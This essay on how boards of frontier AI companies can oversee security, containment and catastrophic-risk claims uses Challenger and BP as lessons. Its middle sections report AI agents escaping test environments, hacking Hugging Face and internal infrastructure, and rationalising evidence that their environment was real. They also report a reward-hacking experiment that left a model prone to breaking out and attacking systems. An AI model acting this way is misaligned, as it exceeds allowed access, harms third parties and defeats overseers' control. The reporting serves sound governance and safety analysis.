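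OpenAI replied that security was one of its main priorities and that it had several layers of protection, some of which use AI (Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*). That may well be true, but OpenAI didn't say in its reply which attackers the layers would stop, so a board should ask management.

According to an archived copy, an earlier version of Anthropic's policy said the company expected to require security against state-level theft if AI dramatically accelerated AI research. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and in November 2026 it told investors that it had met its current threshold for faster AI research. Its directors should know what protection the present policy requires at that threshold, and by what date.

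A rival can also get much of a model's value without stealing the weights, by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based companies had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Research know-how is even harder to protect, because it sits in people's heads as well as in code, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass some of it on. Management could therefore be right that nobody has stolen the weights even if rivals have distilled the company's model and learned its research know-how.

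### Why companies limit outgoing data

The weights of a frontier model are a very large file, which helps the defender because they take a long time to copy out. RAND wrote in 2024 that they already took up terabytes and would grow. Copying out one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, and a little over nine days at 10 megabits a second.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | One terabyte | Five terabytes |
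|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabits a second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4.6 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 46 days |

If a company caps the speed at which data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, a thief who has broken in still needs days to copy them out, and the security team has that long to notice. Anthropic introduced a preliminary version of this control with ASL-3. It hopes eventually to lower the limits until an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems would find it very difficult to copy a model undetected.

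RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting how fast data can leave a company's systems. Some considered it extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought it was ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. If a company's models write a million tokens (word fragments) a second for customers, at about four bytes each, those answers alone need 32 megabits a second. A single limit of 10 megabits a second on the whole service would therefore cut customers off. The company has to set separate limits for different systems, and data can still leave quickly by any route it forgets. The limits also don't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

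A director with no security background could ask how long it would take to copy the company's largest model at today's transfer limits, and how long the company would take to notice. The limits are useful only if the company would notice before the copy was complete.

### When agents got out of their tests

Claims that test environments were isolated proved unreliable in 2026. The most serious case was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test got past controls meant to cut them off from the internet, and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so a board that reviewed only planned releases would not have reviewed it.

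OpenAI missed some early warnings of the Hugging Face breach and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). It discovered its responsibility for the breach almost by accident. After an internal investigation, its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI later paused some of its training.

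OpenAI then brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, along with METR and Redwood Research. But it asked METR and Redwood to review only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two groups produced 91 pages, and that week included many of the key events. But it left out most of the period when staff could have stopped the problem. A board would probably care more about that period than about the attack itself. Directors who commission a review after an incident should choose its dates themselves.

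OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look at its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside partner's test environment was mistakenly left connected to the internet. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, so the people running the tests apparently believed the environment was sealed. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

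Anthropic had been working hard on security at the time. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and made teams meet strict criteria before they went back to their old work. Most had done so by early summer. A June report to the board could have described all this accurately without showing that the program had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic also generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. A director could have found the gap by asking which systems ran the company's models but fell outside the program.

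After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August. It now wants testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, and to monitor runs as they happen. But in the August case AISI reported, the testers had given Claude internet access on purpose, so better isolation alone would not have prevented the incident.

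Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of the summer's incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Meta also disclosed a testing incident in early August, and by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases (Mascellino). The fourth justified a US congressman's doubt that the first three were the only ones. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully answered that question, what was covered by the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed, or whether anyone had warned it beforehand. Directors can ask management such questions directly at their next meeting.

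### Who can copy the weights, and would anyone notice?

Directors can learn a lot by asking how many people and automated accounts can copy the weights, and how that number has changed over the past year. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts with standing access but doesn't give a figure. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens, while others thought that was unnecessary or unworkable. The count should cover access to backup copies and to systems that partners run. If management needs several weeks to produce the number, the company may not be tracking access closely.

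Directors can next ask about the most recent exercise in which outsiders tried to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND expects an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to test what an insider could do. A summary with "no critical findings" could come from such an exercise or from a week spent testing the company's website. Directors can tell which by asking what was off limits, whether the team started with an ordinary employee's access, and how far it got before the company's staff noticed.

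The hardest of these questions is how long a real breach would go unseen, because nobody can count undiscovered breaches. Past cases help. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use its models without permission (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is the figure management will naturally prefer to report, but the access had been open for several weeks. Nobody took any weights. If thieves copying a one-terabyte model went unseen for that long, however, they could take all of it even under the 10-megabit limit.

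Later that summer, offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters, as a blog post on the security content of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out. Two weeks after the post, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. A director should ask which uses it still doesn't cover.

Directors don't have to rely entirely on management's account of security and containment. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. An information-security specialist on the board would be most useful in deciding what such a review should examine and whether the reviewers examined the system closely enough to support their conclusions.

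### What former military and intelligence leaders can judge

Someone with a career in national security, such as OpenAI's Paul Nakasone or Richard Fontaine of Anthropic's trust, has different expertise from a security engineer. That expertise is most useful for judging what foreign governments want and how far they would go to get it, which determines whether a company needs SL4 or SL5 security.

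Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans only for attacks it has read about will therefore underestimate the threat. Even some senior security professionals hadn't heard of certain tools that states use, or assumed they couldn't work. RAND's experts disagreed most about methods outside ordinary computer security, such as recruiting employees, physical break-ins and tampering with suppliers. Someone who has run or investigated such operations can tell a board which are realistic.

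At SL4, RAND also recommends vetting investors and others in positions of influence. This is partly a job for the board, since directors may have to decide whether to accept a foreign fund's money. An engineer who can secure the network may not know how to assess the fund.

These directors can often assess misuse too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of each attack. The estimate depends on what the attackers could have done without AI, and a former intelligence officer may have spent years watching similar groups. If management reported that a group had gained little from the model, this director could ask whether the group had carried out a similar attack before.

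Directors with national-security experience also know how governments work when a company has to share something sensitive. According to Gupta, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. The National Security Agency called such discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, although officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A board in that position has to make choices most directors have never faced: which agency to tell first, what to hand over, and what to do if the agency wants to use the method as well as defend against it. It may also have to judge whether a government request is a legal order or only a strong suggestion.

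### What they usually can't judge

National-security experience gives directors little insight into why a model behaves as it does. OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, while IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses the gaps in monitoring and governance. A former general could probably understand those gaps without help, since armies also miss warnings and react too slowly, but alignment would be much less familiar.

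Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents describes two problems that a director with a national-security background would miss. The first is a tendency it calls motivated reasoning. The models had learned at the start that their environment was simulated, and when they met evidence that it was real, they may have interpreted that evidence in a way that let them keep believing it was simulated. The second is that Claude was willing to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. An insider-threat program that looks for grievances, debts or foreign contacts would detect neither problem.

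The cause may lie in how the model was trained, which is outside the security team's work. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement-learning environments in which it could cheat for a high score. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. This was one experiment, and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause. But if it is right about the connection, one of the best questions a director can ask about containment is how many of the company's training environments reward cheating. A director from the military would probably not ask this unless a colleague who understood machine learning had explained why it mattered. In the spring, Anthropic had flagged more than 10% of its own environments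 for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

### Objections to appointing former officials

Critics can object that these appointments bring companies too close to the state. If a former intelligence chief sits on the board of a company that holds millions of private conversations, users may wonder who else can read them. The experience that helps a director assess a government request may also make that director more inclined to grant it. Supporters can reply that a director who knows the limits of an agency's powers is better able to refuse an improper request than one who finds the agency intimidating, though this depends a great deal on the person. A board could require management to report every government request to the whole safety committee, as far as the law allows, so that no former official handles one alone.

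A second worry, more important for safety, is that people who have spent their careers competing with China may see delay as the greater danger and may be quick to accept releasing a risky model because a rival is close behind. However, much of the public pressure for stronger security has come from former officials. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and whom RAND consulted for its 2024 report, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. Rosen called for isolated systems and tighter limits on employees' access, which she acknowledged could slow the development of new models. Neither sits on the board of a company that would lose money by following the advice, so their example shows only that people with this background can ask for costly safeguards.

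Former leaders may also know less than a board would expect from their titles. A retired general who commanded thousands of hackers may not have examined a computer network for twenty years, and can't tell the board about classified operations. But such a director can recognize when the company needs a classified briefing and help it get one. Rosen thinks the companies need more of these briefings. For the details of access controls or test environments, the board would do better with someone whose recent job was attacking or defending such systems.

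The hardest objection to answer came from a commenter who said Anthropic's trustees understood foreign policy better than loss of control. Boards have few seats, and a national-security expert may fill the one that would otherwise go to a specialist in how models behave. A company whose main danger is theft by a foreign state might reasonably make that choice. After a summer in which the companies' own agents carried out break-ins, the choice is harder to defend if nobody on the board can explain why the agents did it.

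## Testing claims that the remaining risk is acceptable: judgment about rare catastrophes

Directors who are satisfied with the tests, the security and the containment still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk, because no safeguard removes all of it. Management will usually argue for accepting it by claiming that the risk is very low and that the company will stop if it becomes too high. No test result can settle either claim, because the first is about an event that has never happened and the second is about what executives would do under pressure.

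### How NASA's managers got to 1 in 100,000

The space shuttle is the classic example of a claim like the first one. Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers.

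A company director wouldn't have needed to know about rockets to doubt NASA managers' estimate that the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per launch. Feynman pointed out that at that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Feynman also looked at the base rate, meaning how often similar equipment had failed before. NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable if the early flights of new designs were left out. Very careful work might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two of these rockets, so the risk per flight was about double the risk per rocket.

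NASA officials answered that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Directors could ask the same question when an executive says a model must be safe because the company would never release a dangerous one.

Estimates of main engine failure showed the same split. Managers put the chance at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center, who reported to those managers, put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. Asking these people separately would have revealed the disagreement. A board could likewise ask the staff who tested a model for their own estimates, without executives present, before it hears management's. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them, or about 1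 in 68.

### Why a clean record says little

NASA's managers also argued from experience, since all 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely. If the engineers were right about a 1 in 100 risk, the chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. The record was therefore only weak evidence for the managers' estimate. A director who began by giving each side a 50% chance of being right should still have given the engineers a 44% chance after all 24 flights.

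The safety record of AI models is even weaker evidence. The shuttles had much the same design from one flight to the next. Each new frontier model can do things that earlier ones couldn't, so several years without a catastrophe show mainly that weaker models didn't cause one.

NASA's record also wasn't really clean. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and the erosion had gone a third as deep as the cut that made a seal fail in an experiment. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers hadn't meant the seals to erode at all. He compared them to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam, where the bridge's design has failed even though it is still standing.

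Boards of AI companies have to interpret similar near misses. A report on AISI's August incident could truthfully say that the agent's malicious code never got into the public project. But the maintainer's suspicion kept it out, not the testers' safeguards.

### How standards loosen

Feynman found that NASA's rules for approving flights had become gradually less strict, and the engine's turbine blades show how. NASA had started from a rule used in civil aviation, that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice as long as the time NASA wanted to approve. It then changed the rule in several steps:

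1. NASA applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines.
2. After cracks appeared in some blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the earliest point at which it had found a crack. That removed the factor of two.
3. It defended the new limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them.
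4. It counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, where the aviation regulator counted a crack. By this definition, no engine had ever failed.

Feynman thought NASA changed its safety standards "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", because engineers could not work fast enough to meet the original standards and the launch schedule.

Anthropic has also changed a threshold as its models approached it. On 10 February 2026, it said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, a new version of its policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic also dropped its promise to write, for any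 model that crossed the old threshold, an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed the definition again. Under the new definition, a model would not cross the threshold if AI dramatically sped up progress but other factors offset the gain, leaving the overall pace constant.

Anthropic explains these changes by saying that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and has been difficult to define. It published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk anyway, and in November it told investors that it had met the revised threshold, so the changes didn't postpone the question for long. Still, each change came with a reasonable argument, as NASA's did, and a director who sees one change at a time may not notice the overall direction. A board could ask for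 a list of every threshold change since the first version of the policy, showing how close the newest model was to the threshold when each change was made.

### Why an unlikely disaster can dominate the calculation

Analysts compare a small chance of a huge loss with a large chance of a small one by multiplying each loss by its probability to get the expected loss. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from releasing a model and faces two risks.

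| Outcome | Chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incident | 1 in 10 | $50 million | $5 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

The catastrophe is a thousand times less likely, but it accounts for about 95% of the expected loss. The total expected loss of $105 million is well below the expected earnings, so the release looks worthwhile on these numbers. If the real chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is just over $1 billion, and the release no longer looks worthwhile. A tenfold change in a probability that nobody can measure therefore reverses the decision, and NASA's estimates differed by a factor of a thousand.

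The result also depends on whose losses management counts. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put Anthropic's market value at about $1.3 trillion at the end of November. If a disaster cost the world $10 trillion, a calculation that counted only shareholders' losses would leave out at least $8.7 trillion. Directors should therefore ask whether an estimate of expected loss includes losses to people outside the company.

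Critics of this method object that a director could block any release by imagining a large enough disaster. The best safeguard is to ask how the disaster would happen, step by step, and what evidence would make each step more or less likely. If nobody can describe a plausible way for it to happen, the scenario deserves much less weight. Losing control of a model that does AI research deserves more weight, because the companies themselves describe how it could happen.

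### Christiano's 4% and 15%

The most specific public estimate from a director is Christiano's, in his September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

The two figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. A constant risk of 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years. For the total to reach 15%, the chance of getting through years two and three safely has to be 0.85 ÷ 0.96, or about 88.5%. That is a risk of about 6% in each of those years, compared with 4% in the first.

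Christiano cautioned that the numbers are his subjective beliefs about roughly how big the problem is, and that he doesn't claim to have a model that produces "precise or stable estimates". The 6% is therefore best read as a sign that he expects the risk to rise, and a change from 4% to 5% next year shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

His estimate covers the whole industry, so OpenAI's board can't tell from it how much of the risk comes from OpenAI or how much a particular decision would reduce that risk. But if management called the same risk "very low" in a board meeting, Christiano could ask whether they meant 4% and, if they meant something much smaller, which step in his argument they rejected. They might doubt that automated research would speed up progress as much as he expects, or that training models to maximize reward makes them seek power. The board could then look at the evidence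 on that point.

### Why experts and good forecasters disagree

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a board won't settle such disagreements just by finding people who know more. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They made predictions and spent months exchanging arguments.

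The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The gap barely narrowed after the two groups discussed the question and saw each other's reasons.

The experts may have started out more worried, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to make a career of studying the danger. The superforecasters had proved themselves on questions that were settled within months or a few years, which may not prepare anyone to judge an unprecedented event decades away. The institute later found that both groups had underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters more so. That is some reason to give the experts' view more weight, but skill at predicting benchmark scores may not carry over to predicting extinction.

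The two groups nearly agreed about the timing of AGI in the institute's 2026 panel. If AGI, demandingly defined, arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But the institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so the agreement may not mean much.

A board that appoints an expert on catastrophic risk is therefore partly choosing an estimate. In 2022, a board that recruited only from the first group would probably have heard about 3%, and one that recruited only superforecasters would have heard far less. Hiring an AI expert doesn't settle the number either, since Christiano's estimate of 15% within three years is much higher than both.

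### "Low" and "very low"

Companies mostly describe the remaining risk in words. When Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", the change could have meant that the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. It is also hard to imagine an event that would prove either rating wrong, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

Describing a risk in words can also hide disagreement. An engineer who put the shuttle's chance of failure at 1 in 100 and a manager who put it at 1 in 100,000 could both have signed a report that called the risk "low". Their disagreement was visible only because they gave numbers.

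Executives can reasonably object that a number would look more precise than the evidence allows. NASA's estimate of the shuttle's risk was worse, because it was far too low and sounded scientific. But because it was a number, Feynman could work out that it implied launching a shuttle every day for 300 years and expecting to lose only one. He couldn't have done that with "very low". By giving a range such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50", management can acknowledge the uncertainty and still give directors something to question.

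Before a company makes its safety case, regulators in other dangerous industries say how much risk they will tolerate. The US Federal Aviation Administration expects a failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmarks for a reactor are no more than one accident that damages the core in 10,000 years of operation, and no more than one large early release of radiation in 100,000 years.

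An AI company can't honestly copy these figures. Nuclear engineers build their estimates from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts with long records, and no such records exist for a model that deceives its developers. But a board can still decide what risk it would tolerate. The superforecasters, the less worried group, put the extinction risk at 0.4%, or about 1 in 20,000 a year if spread evenly from 2022 to 2100. That is five times the nuclear benchmark for a large release of radiation, a far smaller disaster. The comparison is rough, since one figure is for the whole world and the other is for a single reactor. Still, even a director who agreed with the superforecasters would struggle to call the risk acceptable by nuclear standards.

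Anthropic's policy uses a verbal standard instead, recommending that developers make "a strong argument" that their AI systems won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The policy doesn't quantify "strong" or "substantially", and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. OpenAI gives a more precise figure for how bad an outcome must be, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but that figure doesn't define how likely the company will allow such an outcome to be.

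Before management presents its case, each director could privately write down the highest yearly chance of catastrophe they would accept. If the answers ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the board would know that its members could all vote that the risk is "acceptable" and mean very different things.

### "We will stop if the risk becomes too high"

A promise to stop can make a high risk easier to accept, so directors need to know what would trigger a stop. Anthropic's promise has the longest public history. An early version of its policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outpaced its safety procedures. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the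 risks below acceptable levels.

The commitment was always conditional. Williams and Freund point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second widened the exception to cases where any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause. It argued that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, those developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also thought the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean an expensive pause.

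Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they came to think the company should be honest about that rather than leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

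In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises delays only in certain situations, which depend on what rivals are doing. These promises apply once Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
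| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A rival is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No specific promise to delay |

The policy doesn't list the third situation, which arises when neither of the others applies. Anthropic warned about this situation when it dropped the old commitment. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases the policy doesn't cover, and it remains free to pause. It now says it has met the threshold, so its directors should ask management which row of the table it thinks the company is in, and what evidence about rivals supports that view.

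The risk rating also affects who makes the decision. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, Anthropic's regular assessment of the danger from its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve it only if management's case relies heavily on arguing that rivals create similar risks anyway. If management rates the risk as low in absolute terms, the directors only receive the report, so the most useful question for them to ask may be how management arrived at that rating.

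On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a broader promise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is almost impossible for outsiders to test, because it takes effect only if people whose company depends on the belief change their minds. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts that AI can be built safely more than he argues for it. A board could ask Amodei to write down now what evidence would change his mind.

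A more testable promise would look like *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by GovAI. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work every time a model failed. They would notify other developers, who would pause related work too, and all of them would resume only after reaching set safety thresholds. Directors can check whether their own company's promise also specifies what starts a pause, what work stops, and what has to happen before it restarts.

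Companies have shown they can pause temporarily. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News. Amodei said this was not a response to a particular safety problem. Investors reacted favorably, with Nolan (2026) reporting in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped. OpenAI said its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage (The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). A pause of a few weeks is encouraging, but weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant letting a rival overtake it for good.

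OpenAI published a promise of its own on 30 November. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes the company as saying it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It suggested defining the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The thresholds would give a pause a measurable trigger. But OpenAI proposed them as a shared industry standard, so directors would need to ask what the company will do if its rivals refuse.

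Anthropic's board may soon get a chance to improve the company's promise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a new policy on the pace of development by that date. Directors could insist that the policy name a trigger, who decides whether it has been met, and the conditions for resuming development.

### Whether directors can learn this judgment

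Much of this skill can be taught. Any director can learn to look for a base rate, turn a percentage into a number of years or launches, and ask who produced an estimate. Feynman was a physicist rather than a rocket engineer, and he relied mostly on arithmetic and conversations with engineers. He also had the time and authority to talk to them, and a part-time director has to ask for both.

Directors could improve with practice too. Before each meeting, they could write down the chance that the company will report a serious incident by the next one, or that a new model will cross a threshold, and later compare their estimates with what happened. Within a couple of years, a director who is usually overconfident would probably know it. Practice on ordinary events won't show whether someone is good at judging catastrophes, though, because nobody can check estimates this way for events that have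 never happened.

Some habits of judgment are easier for a board to get by recruiting people who have them than by teaching its directors. Feynman found that the shuttle program checked its flight software very well. An independent group tested each program as a hostile customer would, and everyone treated any error it found as very serious, although it had found only about six. Managers had recently suggested cutting back these expensive tests because so little was going wrong. Someone who has worked in such a group, in aviation or at a nuclear plant, would immediately recognize that argument if an AI company's executives made it about safety testing.

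The hardest part is refusing when the case for going ahead sounds reasonable and a delay would be expensive. Training may not help directors much with that, but writing down a limit before they hear management's case might, because they would then have to justify any change to each other.

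## Whether missing expertise explains past disasters: BP and Boeing

After fatal accidents at the oil company BP and the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, investigators and shareholders demanded directors with safety expertise. Like the board of HBOS, both boards had consisted mostly of people who had succeeded in other fields. If missing expertise was the problem, the experts who joined later should have made a difference. A rough test of this is possible because official investigators and a court have recorded much of what the directors knew.

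### What BP's board saw before Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers starting up a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped through a stack that vented into the open air, and the explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. The CSB is the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

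At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) examines safety oversight at all five of BP's American refineries. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame or look for the causes of the explosion, so its findings are about how BP oversaw its refineries in general.

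BP's directors heard about process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. Every year from 1999 to 2005, management reported to a board committee on the condition of BP's plants, the risks it saw and its plans to address them. But the board depended on management for information, and Baker and colleagues found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

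BP mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, but most injuries come from slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which have little to do with explosions. If a refinery halves its injuries by giving workers better boots, its safety figures look twice as good but the chance of an explosion stays the same. A frontier AI company could make a similar mistake by telling directors that its model gives customers fewer harmful answers, which is little evidence of whether the model, working as an agent, would break into another company's computers.

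Another reason was that staff combined figures as they passed them upwards, so the figures that reached the head of refining and marketing no longer showed each refinery separately. Suppose four refineries are late with 2% or 3% of their inspections and the fifth is late with 30%. The average is only about 8%, which might worry nobody. Directors can avoid this by asking for the worst result as well as the average.

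BP's directors had reasons to look harder at safety. Its plant in Grangemouth, Scotland, had serious accidents in 2000, and Texas City had three major accidents in 2004 alone. Audits of the US refineries kept finding the same faults. According to the CSB, BP executives nevertheless told Texas City to cut its 2005 budget by another 25%.

Baker and colleagues wrote that executives either didn't receive information suggesting problems at particular refineries or didn't respond to it effectively. Claims Journal (2007) reported that Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, made a similar charge against both the executives and the board. An expert director would have been most useful if the warnings had reached the board and nobody understood them. If the warnings never arrived, BP needed better reporting first. Merritt and Baker and colleagues left both possibilities open.

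### BP's response and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

The CSB approved its final report 5–0 on 20 March 2007, according to EHS Today's *CSB Approves BP Report in Unanimous Vote* (2007). It found that no BP director had a background in refinery operations or process safety. It recommended that BP appoint another non-executive director with "specific professional expertise and experience in refinery operations and process safety" and put that person on the board's safety committee.

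BP agreed with the aim but took a different approach. It promised to adopt the Baker panel's recommendations (Convenience Store News' *Panel Finds Dangerous Conditions*), including that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years. BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the panel, as the monitor. He was not a director and had no vote on the board.

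On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and starting one of the largest oil spills in history. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster blamed management failures at BP and its main contractors. On the day of the explosion, BP and Transocean managers were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious injury. The Baker panel had explained three years earlier why injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, but people were still treating low rates as evidence of safety.

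The changes that followed Texas City may have been too narrow. The panel's charter covered only US refineries, and the monitor's job was to follow up on the panel's recommendations. Offshore drilling involves different equipment and a different part of BP, but the panel's broader advice on measuring process safety applied there too. A board that treats an accident as a refinery problem may not check whether other parts of the company are making the same mistake.

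BP appointed Frank Bowman, a retired US admiral, to its board in November 2010, more than three and a half years after the CSB's recommendation. Bowman had run the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, which had more than 100 reactors, and had served on the Baker panel. He was a safety expert who knew BP's refineries, though he hadn't made his career in refining.

The CSB closed its recommendation in May 2016 as "Acceptable Alternative Action". It accepted the safety committee's regular monitoring, several new directors with relevant experience, and the committee's outside expert adviser in place of the single appointment it had asked for.

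BP has had no disaster on the scale of Texas City or Deepwater Horizon since Bowman joined its board, but it is hard to credit him for that, because BP also sold the Texas City refinery, pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the blowout, and accepted outside monitors as part of the plea. In September 2022, after he left the board, two workers died in a fire at BP's Toledo refinery, one of the five the panel had studied.

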